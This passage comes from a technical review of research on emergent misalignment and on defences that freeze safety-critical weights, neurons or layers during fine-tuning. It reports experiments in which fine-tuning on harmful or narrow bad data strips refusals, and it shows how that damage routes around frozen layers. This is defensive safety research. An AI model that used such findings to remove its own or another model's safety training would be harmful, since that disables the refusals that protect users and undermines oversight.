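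Nadaf compared the three models that Turner and colleagues had published, one for each kind of bad advice. The models' activations shifted in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 means exactly the same direction, while matched random adapters scored 0.11. The parts of the network involved also overlap somewhat. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) finds that three of the five most important attention heads, the components that move information between words, recur in every misaligned fine-tune it examined.

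But these figures may overstate the overlap. A model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, whatever the text. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026) corrected for this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, the similarity between the directions for financial and sports advice fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The closest pair, insecure code and medical advice, still had a similarity of 0.27. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice did not fix its misalignment, whereas removing the model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 21% to 10%.

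Models also seem able to misbehave this way before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same text through an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once with instructions describing the speaker as careful, and extracted a few directions from the differences in its activations. Adding these directions to the same model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

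Blocking the same directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones left the rate at 27.5%. A serious drawback was that the model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, perhaps because giving reckless advice on one subject is already part of a general disposition toward misalignment.

Nadaf then barred the weights from changing along those directions. With this restriction, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without it. This is not an exact counterpart to the earlier test, because it trained fewer kinds of matrices. It is still a poor result for weight restrictions, because training produced the misbehaviour even with directions that can cause it blocked.

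### Rank and the spread of misbehaviour

Whether a higher rank limits the spread of misbehaviour seems to depend on the model and the training data. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, the share of misaligned answers fell as the rank rose, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. With full fine-tuning, the share was 0.3%, and it stayed near zero in four repeated runs.

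One proposed explanation is that a very small adapter is too small to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training draws on a general "bad character" that the model already has, whereas a larger update can learn the skill itself. Full fine-tuning shifted the activations about 1.75 times as far as the rank-one adapter did, yet caused far less broad misalignment, which fits poorly with the idea that moving a model less keeps it safer.

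The pattern did not hold for smaller models or for other data. Training the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5 on insecure code caused little broad misalignment at any rank. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice instead, about 22% of its answers were misaligned.

Results for the models' activations also differ. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code runs, adapters of every rank moved the activations towards the misaligned direction, while full fine-tuning moved them away from it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked activations along seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and found no such reversal. The activations drifted in nearly the same direction with adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128, and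 full fine-tuning on bad advice moved them in much the same direction as adapters did. The protection that Drake and Eberstadt saw from a larger update may therefore be specific to insecure code, which is further from ordinary conversation than bad advice is.

Differences between models can matter more than any of this. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets with the same rank-32 adapter settings. They scored each model by dividing the increase in its misbehaviour rate by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved on 20% of prompts before training and 60% after would score (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. Averaged over eight kinds of misbehaviour, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since the model also dropped 6.7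 points on tests of general capability.

Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen3.8-27B's score might be due to where the adapters were placed, but they did not test this. Only 16 of the model's 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 pass information between words by a different mechanism, which the adapters did not modify. Even if this explanation is right, choosing which layers to adapt would not be a dependable safeguard, because Turner and colleagues misaligned another Qwen model through a single adapter.

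### Gentler training and penalties

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually learned the new task before they began to misbehave elsewhere, so stopping early avoided most of the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. Where stopping early was not possible, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tune but found no strong run that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data equally well. Both results can be true if the safer models have learned slightly less of the data.

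Another approach lets the weights change but adds a penalty for moving the model away from the original during training. Kaczér and colleagues tested two such penalties on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one on the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models' outputs and one on the distance between their activations. They also tried mixing in 5% harmless examples, chosen because misaligned models assign them much lower probability than the original model does. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions, from single runs.

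| Training | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.8% | 25.3% |
| Penalty on outputs | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| Penalty on activations | 20.2% | 26.8% |
| Selected harmless examples | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The penalty on outputs worked well against misalignment but could prevent legitimate learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions, while training with the penalty reached 1% at best. The penalty did no harm on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese. Soligo and colleagues found that a little further training without the penalty brought the broad misalignment back, so its protection may also be short-lived.

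The selected examples gave the best results overall, although this method does not restrict which weights can change. They cut emergent misalignment by about 94% on average across four datasets, and the model learned the swapped arithmetic as well as it did under ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned the narrow bad advice about as well, so the method would not stop a customer from training a model to give dangerous medical advice.

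## Freezing the individual weights that matter most for safety

A more direct restriction is to find the weights that refusals depend on and keep them fixed while everything else trains. Much of the argument over whether this works goes back to Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They found such weights in Meta's Llama-2 chat models and showed that refusals collapse when those weights are removed. However, freezing the weights did not stop fine-tuning from removing the refusals.

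### Scoring weights on refusals and on everyday text

To score a weight, Wei and colleagues estimated how much the model's loss on a text would change if that weight were set to zero. The score is

|w × g|,

where w is the weight and g is the gradient of the loss. If w is 0.5 and g is 0.2, deleting the weight should change the loss by about 0.1. This score, called SNIP, comes from research on pruning, which shrinks networks by deleting weights they barely need.

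They averaged the scores over harmful requests paired with refusals, and separately over everyday instructions paired with ordinary answers. The refusal scores alone could not isolate the weights specific to safety, because some weights are needed to write any sensible sentence, including a refusal. Deleting the weights with the highest refusal scores destroyed the 7-billion-weight model's refusals, but it also lowered the model's average accuracy on six general tests from 0.58 to about 0.35, roughly the level of guessing.

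The researchers selected only the weights that ranked high for refusals but not for everyday text, about 3% of the model. Deleting them made the model answer nearly all the harmful requests, while its accuracy stayed above 0.5. The loss of accuracy could still be substantial, because guessing scores almost 0.4, so a fall from 0.58 to 0.5 would erase over a third of the model's gain over guessing. A second search, for directions in each matrix rather than single weights, gave a cleaner result. In one case, the model answered 71% of harmful requests with its accuracy still at 0.58.

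### What happened when they froze them

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples while freezing a growing share of its weights, starting with those that scored highest on refusals. Then they gave the model 100 harmful requests and searched the answers for refusal phrases. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
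|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

The smallest freeze should have covered almost all of the isolated 3% of weights, but it had no effect. Freezing nearly half the model made no difference with 50 or 100 fine-tuning examples. Only the runs on ten examples improved much. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, which would make the preservation premise false.

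I would be a mistake to read this table as the last word, though, because the experiment has some weaknesses.

No control run froze an equal number of randomly chosen weights, so even the improvement with ten examples might come from training fewer weights rather than from protecting the ones that matter most for safety.

The unrestricted training was also unusually destructive. After training on only 100 harmless examples, the model answered 94% of the requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had measured 16.1% on the same model after a full pass over Alpaca, although they used a different scorer. Kim and colleagues showed that gentler training settings alone can prevent much of this kind of damage, so a freeze that fails against such harsh training might still work against milder training.

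The score itself may be a poor fit for the job. SNIP estimates what happens when a weight is deleted, but fine-tuning doesn't delete weights. It moves a great many of them slightly. Take two invented weights:

| Weight | Gradient | SNIP score | Change in loss if the weight moves by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

SNIP ranks the first weight higher, so freezing only a few weights would protect it. But a small change to the second weight has fifty times the effect of an equal change to the first.

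### Strengthening safety neurons before the task

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, tried to protect refusals without freezing anything during the new task. They define a neuron as a whole row or column of a weight matrix. They count a neuron as a safety neuron if silencing it changes the layer's output by more than a set threshold for every harmful request in a collection.

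These neurons held less than 1% of the weights. Silencing about 0.5% of neurons raised the average attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4.2% to 87.2%, while silencing as many random neurons raised it only to 6.0%. The model's average score on two general tests fell from 36.5 to 34.8, slightly below the 35.6 it scored with random neurons silenced. This is good evidence that the neurons matter for refusals, but like the deletion experiment above, it doesn't show that freezing them would be enough to preserve refusals.

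Zhao and colleagues used the safety neurons in two methods. SN-Tune gives a model a short extra round of safety training in which only the safety neurons can change. RSN-Tune does the same but leaves out any safety neuron that is also a "foundation neuron", one that the same search finds important for Wikipedia text. The idea is that later fine-tuning will mostly disturb the foundation neurons, so the extra safety training should change only other neurons.

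They then fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Model | Before mathematics | After, no preparation | After, with SN-Tune | After, with RSN-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 41% | 38% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 79% | 72% | 41% |

All the versions learned the mathematics about equally well. SN-Tune barely helped, and RSN-Tune helped noticeably more, which supports the idea that the location of the safety training matters. But RSN-Tune was far from a full defence, since Llama still went from answering none of the harmful requests to about a quarter of them.

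Zhao and colleagues attribute the remaining damage to a shortage of safety neurons that are not also foundation neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) similarly reports that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap heavily. If this overlap is general, safety may be hard to separate from a model's other abilities, a problem that also arises in the work on safety directions.

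The searches also don't agree well on where the important weights are. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhao and colleagues found 77% of the safety neurons in the attention parts of the network. Wei and colleagues found safety and general ability easiest to separate in the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each word separately. Both findings can be true because the two groups define importance differently. But this means that which weights count as safety-critical depends partly on the search method, so a defender has to decide which search to trust.

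### Training only the weights that refusals depend on least

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, designed a score that is closer to what fine-tuning does. For a weight w, it is

|σ × (change in S per unit change in w)|,

where S is the average safety of the model's answers to harmful requests and σ estimates how far the weight is likely to move. SNIP, by comparison, assumes that a weight moves in proportion to its own size. The estimate σ is a standard deviation taken from the finished model. A single weight has only one value there, so σ presumably describes the group of weights it belongs to. That makes it an educated guess about fine-tuning rather than a measurement of it.

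To measure S, the model writes an answer and a judge, Llama Guard, gives the probability that it is safe. But the model picks one whole word at a time, and a tiny change in a weight usually leaves the pick unchanged, so the picks provide no useful gradient. Qi, Wu and colleagues replaced each pick with a weighted blend of all the possible words. The blend changes smoothly with the model's weights, which makes it possible to calculate how each weight affects the judge's score.

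To check the score, they added random noise to the 1% of weights it ranked highest in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, rose from 15.3% to 59.1%. It rose to 37.6% when they instead added noise to the top 1% ranked by SNIP, to 28.5% with the safety-neuron method's top 1%, and to 15.6% with a random 1%. They computed the score from a different set of requests, so it was not simply fitted to HarmBench. Adding noise also approximates fine-tuning better than deleting weights does, although fine-tuning, unlike noise, pushes weights in chosen directions.

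Their fine-tuning method, Safety Preserving Adaptation (SPA), trains only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores and freezes the other 90%. In the comparison runs, they trained a random 10% of weights instead. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an attack success rate of 15.0% before fine-tuning.

| Task | Attack success, random 10% | Attack success, SPA | Task score, random 10% | Task score, SPA |
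|---|---|---|---|---|
| News classification | 25.4% | 15.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 |
| Medical questions | 24.1% | 16.1% | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 26.1% | 15.6% | 77.8 | 78.0 |

After training on news, the share of harmful answers rose by 0.8 points with SPA, or about three more answers out of 400, compared with about 42 more with the random selection. The pattern held for two Qwen2.5 models. Across all three models and tasks, the share on HarmBench rose by at most 1.1 points with SPA and at least 8.8 with the random selection. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised, it rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points with SPA and 15.3 to 17.8 with the random selection.

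This is the strongest evidence for protecting individual weights. Both methods trained the same number of weights and learned the tasks equally well, so neither the amount of freezing nor a failure to learn explains the gap. A stricter control would also match how far the weights moved, since Kim and colleagues found that models tend to become less safe the further their weights move.

SPA's results don't support the original idea of freezing a few important weights and training the rest, because SPA freezes nearly everything. The random runs also froze 90% of the model and still lost about ten points, so refusals must depend on weights well outside any small critical set. SPA does show that a model can have enough unimportant weights to learn a narrow task. A larger or more varied dataset might require training more than a tenth of the model, and refusals would depend a little more on each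 additional weight trained.

Researchers also have to work out the list of weights for each model. Qi, Wu and colleagues found that the high-scoring weights are in different parts of the network in mixture-of-experts models, which send each word through only some of their weights.

### Freezing in rotated coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues call their method of freezing weights in new coordinates WSR-Tune. For each weight matrix W, it works as follows:

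1. Run harmful requests and their refusals through the model, and record the lists of numbers that enter the matrix. These form the columns of a matrix H.
2. Decompose HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions of length one, sorted by how strongly the recorded inputs point along them.
3. Rewrite the weights as W̃ = WU. Nothing about the model's behaviour changes, because W̃Uᵀ gives back W exactly.
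4. Score each number in W̃ by the size of its gradient on the refusals, added up over the examples.
5. Freeze the top 10% and train the rest on the new task.

A 2 by 2 matrix shows why the rotation can help. Suppose its first row is (3, 1), its second row doesn't matter, and every harmful request enters the matrix as a multiple of (1, 1). The model refuses when the first output is high, and for the input (1, 1) that output is 3 + 1 = 4. The new task's input is (1, −1), which gives a first output of 3 − 1 = 2, and training needs to raise that to 6.

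If the top-left weight is frozen, only the weight of 1 can change. Training changes it to −3, which produces the 6 the task needs but reduces the refusal output to zero.

Because the harmful inputs all lie along (1, 1), the columns of U are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. In these coordinates the row (3, 1) becomes 4/√2 and 2/√2, or about 2.83 and 1.41. The first number alone determines the output for harmful requests, so WSR-Tune freezes it. Training raises the second to 6/√2, or about 4.24. Converting back to the original coordinates gives the row (5, −1).

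| | First row of W | Output for a harmful request | Output for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Top-left weight frozen | (3, −3) | 0 | 6 |
| First new coordinate frozen | (5, −1) | 4 | 6 |

Both versions learn the task with one weight in the row frozen, but only the second still refuses, even though both of its ordinary weights have changed.

Real safety and task inputs overlap along the frozen directions. Kim, Won and colleagues measured how much of the inputs' squared size fell along those directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. With 10% of the weights frozen in the rotated coordinates, the share was 53% for safety examples and 36% for mathematics. With 10% of the ordinary weights frozen, it was 32% and 29%. The rotation therefore makes the freeze more selective, but the freeze still restricts much of what the task uses. The protection also applies only within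 each matrix. If training changes earlier layers, a harmful request can reach a later matrix as a different input, and the frozen values no longer guarantee the same output.

### How much the rotation adds

Freezing 10% of the weights in the rotated coordinates protected safety training better than freezing 50% of the ordinary weights. Kim, Won and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and averaged its attack success rate over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which rewrite a request to get past refusals. With nothing frozen, the average was 53.8%. Freezing 10%, 30% and 50% of the ordinary weights reduced it to 34.0%, 21.4% and 18.4%. Freezing 10% in the rotated coordinates reduced it to 14.7%.

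Their ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, gives a different picture. It uses Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on school mathematics.

| Restriction | Average attack success | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Important ordinary weights frozen | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| WSR-Tune | 6.9% | 39.0% |

Freezing well-chosen ordinary weights removes 11.6 of the 13.9 points that WSR-Tune removes. Adding the rotation removes the other 2.3 but lowers accuracy by 1.4 points. The choice of weights seems to matter, because a freeze adapted from Wei and colleagues only reached 15.8% in the same setting. Still, a test with a random mask would have shown more clearly how much of the reduction comes from the choice of weights and how much from training fewer of them.

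A gap of 2.3 points is also about as large as the differences between versions of WSR-Tune that ought to perform alike. Using half as much data to score the weights gave 9.1%, practically the same as freezing ordinary weights. Two other choices of output coordinates, which carry no information about safety, gave 8.2% and 8.4%. Freezing 20%, 30% and 40% gave 5.6%, 8.1% and 5.3%, with no steady trend. All runs used one random seed.

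Freezing only 1% in the new coordinates gave 6.8%, as good a result as freezing 10%. Refusals may be that concentrated after the rotation, or the rotation may make training less damaging to them regardless of what is frozen. The second is possible because the training algorithm, AdamW, scales its steps separately for each number, so it takes a different path when the coordinates change. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would distinguish the two explanations, but the lowest reported ratio is 1%.

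### The comparison with safety-neuron methods

Kim, Won and colleagues also compared WSR-Tune with SN-Tune and RSN-Tune on six models. They trained the Llama-3 models on competition mathematics and the others on school mathematics. The table shows the average attack success rate.

| Model | No restriction | SN-Tune | RSN-Tune | WSR-Tune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.8% | 27.2% | 20.7% | 6.9% |
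| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 10.0% | 29.0% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 8.7% | 21.8% | 24.5% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 9.3% | 54.4% | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.6% | 37.6% | 38.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 5.4% | 36.9% | 41.2% | 5.0% |

SN-Tune did worse than no restriction on every model, but this probably wasn't a test of the method as its inventors intended it. Kim, Won and colleagues describe SN-Tune as freezing the safety neurons during the new task. The original method instead trains only the safety neurons, on refusals, before the task. In the original test, this left Llama slightly safer than no preparation did.

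Freezing can't easily explain the numbers either. The safety neurons made up at most 1% of the weights, so freezing them should give almost the same result as no restriction, rather than turn 9.3% into 54.4%. A more likely explanation is that the models started with different amounts of safety training. Kim, Won and colleagues gave their models an extra round of full safety training before the task. If the SN-Tune models got only the short, narrow round of the original method, they would have been much less safe to begin with. Either way, the table is weak evidence on whether protecting safety neurons works.

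The comparison in the SPA experiments has a similar problem. Qi, Wu and colleagues held RSN-Tune to the same 10% limit on trainable weights during task training, although the original method has no such limit. RSN-Tune did only slightly better than random selection under this limit.

In the other columns, which are easier to interpret, WSR-Tune beat unrestricted training on all six models. On the two Llama-2 models, this result held when a judge model replaced the search for refusal phrases. But the benefit was much larger on those older models than on Qwen or Gemma, where unrestricted training left little to improve.

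The unrestricted baseline may also have been weak in places. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary low-rank adapter scored 25.3% on the mathematics test with an attack success rate of 5.8%. WSR-Tune was about as safe but scored only 13.7%, and unrestricted full fine-tuning scored 12.1%, so the adapter was the better choice for that model. WSR-Tune was the better choice for Llama-2-13B-Chat, where the adapter's accuracy was within a point of WSR-Tune's but its attack success rate was 21.6%, compared with 1.4% for WSR-Tune.

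Adding refusals to the training data is a simpler alternative to freezing weights. In a test on school science questions, adding safety examples equal to 10% of the data gave an attack success rate of 11.2%, and WSR-Tune gave 11.3% with the same accuracy. On Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on mathematics, WSR-Tune did better, with a rate of 6.9% against 13.6% for adding safety examples. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, combining the two methods halved the attack success rate compared with adding safety examples alone.

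### Why freezing failed in one test and helped in others

The later results do not necessarily contradict those of Wei and colleagues, because fine-tuning did much less damage to safety in the later experiments. In the 2024 experiment, unrestricted training left a model that answered 94% of plain harmful requests. In the WSR-Tune experiments, Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused every plain request after unrestricted training on mathematics. All of its failures came from jailbreaks, so the freeze preserved resistance to disguised requests. Under these milder conditions, even the freeze adapted from the 2024 work helped, cutting the average from 20.8% to 15.8%.

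The kind of data may matter as well as the settings. Alpaca teaches a model to comply with all sorts of instructions, which is close to the opposite of refusing. School mathematics and news classification teach much narrower skills. A fair test of SPA or WSR-Tune against the original result would be to train on Alpaca until an unrestricted model loses most of its refusals, then check whether freezing the weights prevents that loss.

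All of these experiments used harmless task data, so they only tested whether a freeze can stop fine-tuning from weakening safety training as a side effect. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data can get around a freeze of two-thirds of the weights. In most tests with harmful data, researchers froze whole layers rather than individual weights.

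## Freezing the layers where refusal is found

Freezing whole layers is much simpler than freezing individual weights. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for it, arguing that a few consecutive layers in the middle of a model are crucial for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. If fine-tuning doesn't change these "safety layers", the model should keep refusing harmful requests.

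### Finding the safety layers

Li, Yao and colleagues began by comparing pairs of requests, some with two harmless requests and others with one harmless and one harmful. At each layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations for the two requests at the end of the prompt, just before the answer starts. This measure equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A clear gap in similarity between the two kinds of pair appeared in the middle layers. The same comparison on pretrained models suggested that safety training had created the gap.

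The gap shows only roughly where the safety layers are. To find where they begin and end, the researchers used a side effect of safety training. Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" Multiplying the weights in the safety layers by a number above 1 makes these mistaken refusals more common.

The researchers amplified a small band of layers in this way, widened it one layer at a time and counted the mistaken refusals. The count should rise if a newly added layer matters for safety. Amplifying a layer that doesn't matter dilutes the effect of the others.

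The resulting bands are narrow. Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on the paper list layers 6 to 12 of the 32 layers in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and bands of five to nine layers in three other small models. Qi, Wu and colleagues scored individual weights and also found many safety-critical ones in the middle layers of ordinary models. In mixture-of-experts models they found them in the late layers, so a defender could not assume that the middle layers are the right ones to freeze.

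Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT) is the defence built on this search. It trains every layer except the safety layers, whose gradients are set to zero so that their weights don't change. Li, Yao and colleagues report that SPPFT preserved much more of the models' safety than full fine-tuning did, with similar performance on the new task and less computation. This held for ordinary instruction data and for backdoored data, which trains a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

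Baek acknowledges testing only a few models, on a private set of 721 items, and not trying strong jailbreaks. Baek lists harmful data among the training data used in the tests, but Lee and colleagues say the published tests used only backdoored or ordinary instruction data. Lee and colleagues ran their own tests with harmful data, both on the published bands and on bands they located by a different method.

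### Harmful requests still look different to a damaged model

Lee and colleagues trained adapters for six safety-trained models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B and its derivative Tulu-3-8B, OLMo 2 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They used between 5 and 100 harmful examples, with three runs for each amount. They counted an answer as a refusal only if it contained a recognisable refusal phrase and read as fluent text. The original models refused at least 91% of harmful requests, but after training on 100 harmful examples, the models refused at most 6%.

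The researchers first checked whether the damaged models still represented harmful requests differently from harmless ones. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations. They fitted it on the original model and applied it unchanged to the damaged ones.

The probe was measured by the chance that it scores a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. Across the six models, this chance ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 after training on 100 harmful examples. A classifier based only on which words a request contained reached about 0.84, and the probe beat it in 67 of 72 measurements.

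This seems to support the view of Guo and colleagues that a fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition. But as a control, Lee and colleagues fitted fresh probes on three pretrained models without safety training. Those probes scored 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. Most of what the probe detects therefore comes from pretraining, so still finding it after fine-tuning does little to show whether safety training survived.

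The control also limits what one can conclude from the gap that Li, Yao and colleagues found. Pretrained models already distinguish the two kinds of request, and safety training seems to make the difference more prominent.

The probe was also much worse at yes-or-no decisions than at ranking. With its original cutoff, its accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of the 72 measurements, because fine-tuning had shifted the scores. Resetting the cutoff using only harmless prompts helped somewhat, raising average accuracy on new prompts for Llama from 60% to 71%. A provider might be able to use such a probe to flag harmful requests, but resetting its cutoff does not make the model refuse them.

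### The depth at which refusal returns

Lee and colleagues used activation patching, as Guo and colleagues had, to locate the damage. They replaced the damaged model's internal state at one chosen layer with the original model's, both while the model read the prompt and as it wrote each word.

If the model refuses after this replacement, its later layers can still turn a healthy state into a refusal, even though fine-tuning has changed them too. The researchers tried one layer after another to find the shallowest one at which a healthy state was enough to produce refusal. They defined the recovery depth as the first measured layer where refusal reached at least half of its maximum under patching.

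Refusal returned abruptly as the replacement moved to later layers. In Llama after 100 harmful examples, replacing the state at layer 12 (counting from 0) produced refusals at most 5% of the time, while replacing it at layer 15 did so 77% to 91% of the time. In the other models, the recovery depth was between about half and four fifths of the way through the network. It was greater after 100 examples than after the smallest number that had removed each model's refusals.

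Inserting any foreign state might trigger a stock refusal, so Lee and colleagues tried states that the original Llama had produced for other prompts. States from harmless prompts led to refusals at most 10% of the time at any layer. States from a different harmful request restored about half of the refusals at layer 18 and nearly all of them at layer 27. So the inserted state carries information about harm, and in the middle layers some of that information is specific to the request.

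### Freezing every layer up to that depth

These results suggest a defence. If a healthy state at layer 15 is enough to make Llama refuse, then freezing every layer up to that point should keep that state healthy and preserve refusals. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17, slightly more than needed, and repeated the training on 100 harmful examples. They did the same for the other five models, using a boundary suited to each.

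Freezing these layers did not preserve refusal in any of the six cases. Refusal rates ended between 0% and 4%, about the same as with no freeze. As a matched control, the researchers froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of the network, and refusal rates ended at 7% or less.

Adapters do not explain the failure, because full fine-tuning on Llama with the same layers frozen also left refusal at 0% to 1%. Lee and colleagues then used full fine-tuning to test the exact layer bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published, on the same four models. After training on 100 harmful examples, refusal fell from at least 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band of higher layers gave similar results on every model, and slightly better ones on Llama-2.

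These runs show that the published results for SPPFT on ordinary data don't extend to harmful data. They don't overturn the published results themselves, which Lee and colleagues did not try to reproduce. Lee and colleagues describe an attacker who knows which layers are frozen, but the training didn't need a clever adversary. They simply trained the remaining layers on the same harmful examples.

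### Where the damage went

Patching can correctly locate the damage and still point to a defence that fails, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal margin is above zero, and the lower and upper layers each add to or subtract from that margin.

| Situation | Change from lower layers | Change from upper layers | Refusal margin |
|---|---|---|---|
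| Before fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| After unrestricted fine-tuning | −6 | −1 | −3 |
| Same model, healthy lower state copied in | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| After fine-tuning with lower layers frozen | 0 | −6 | −2 |

Unrestricted training happens to do most of its damage in the lower layers, so copying in an undamaged state from those layers restores refusal. But this only shows where that training made its changes. When the lower layers are frozen, training can make the whole change in the upper layers.

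Lee and colleagues observed this kind of relocation in Llama. They froze progressively more of the model, and each time they repeated the harmful training and remeasured the recovery depth.

| Frozen layers | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0 to 11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0 to 17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0 to 23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0 to 27 | 30 or deeper in all three |

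Freezing layers 0 to 17 forces the recovery depth up to at least layer 18, the first layer that training can change. The original and damaged models have identical states up to layer 17, so copying those states changes nothing. But the recovery depth moved about ten layers beyond layer 18. In the other five models, it ended up between two and nine layers above the frozen boundary.

Patching in the opposite direction supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained a Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen, then copied its state at layer 28 into the original Llama. This reduced the original model's refusal rate from at least 93% to zero. Copying the same layer's state from a Llama trained on harmless data left refusal at 78% to 85%.

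As the researchers froze more layers, the total size of the update fell to 55% of what it was without a freeze, while the average change to each matrix that could still train rose to 157% of what it was. Kim and colleagues had found that models tend to be less safe the further their weights move, but here a much smaller total movement still removed nearly all refusals. Limiting the distance does not guarantee safety when training on harmful examples, because the remaining movement can be concentrated on removing refusal.

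Different methods of locating refusal don't agree on its depth either. Lee and colleagues looked for the last layer in which the original model adds to the single direction that earlier research had linked to refusal. That layer was above the recovery depth in two models and below it in two others. Removing the direction at the final layer alone was enough to eliminate refusal, so a model can lose its refusals there even if its lower layers work properly.

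### Leaving only a few layers trainable

A provider could let customers train only the last one or two layers of the network and freeze the rest. On Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi, training those layers on 100 harmful examples still reduced refusal rates to between 0% and 13%.

The two OLMo models retained their refusal behavior much better. With two trainable layers, the smaller model refused 33% to 50% of harmful requests and the larger one 71% to 78%. With only one trainable layer, the smaller model refused 66% to 73% and the larger one 90% to 96%. Llama Guard, the automated judge, rated none of the larger model's answers unsafe in any of the three runs with one trainable layer.

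Leaving the same number of layers trainable at the start of the network protected both OLMo models less well, so for them the position of the frozen layers matters as well as the number. Lee and colleagues don't explain why OLMo differs. A single trainable layer may also be too little for many legitimate tasks, which these runs did not test.

Training only four layers at the start of the network seriously damaged safety in all six models. Refusal rates were then between 0% and 32%, and Llama Guard rated at least half of the answers unsafe. This is a particular problem for methods such as SPPFT, which freeze a band of layers in the middle and leave the earlier layers free to change.

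### What the freeze did protect

The freeze looks useless against 100 harmful examples when measured by refusal scores, but better when measured by Llama Guard's ratings. The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe, as a range over three runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | No freeze | Freeze up to recovery depth | Matched freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
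| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
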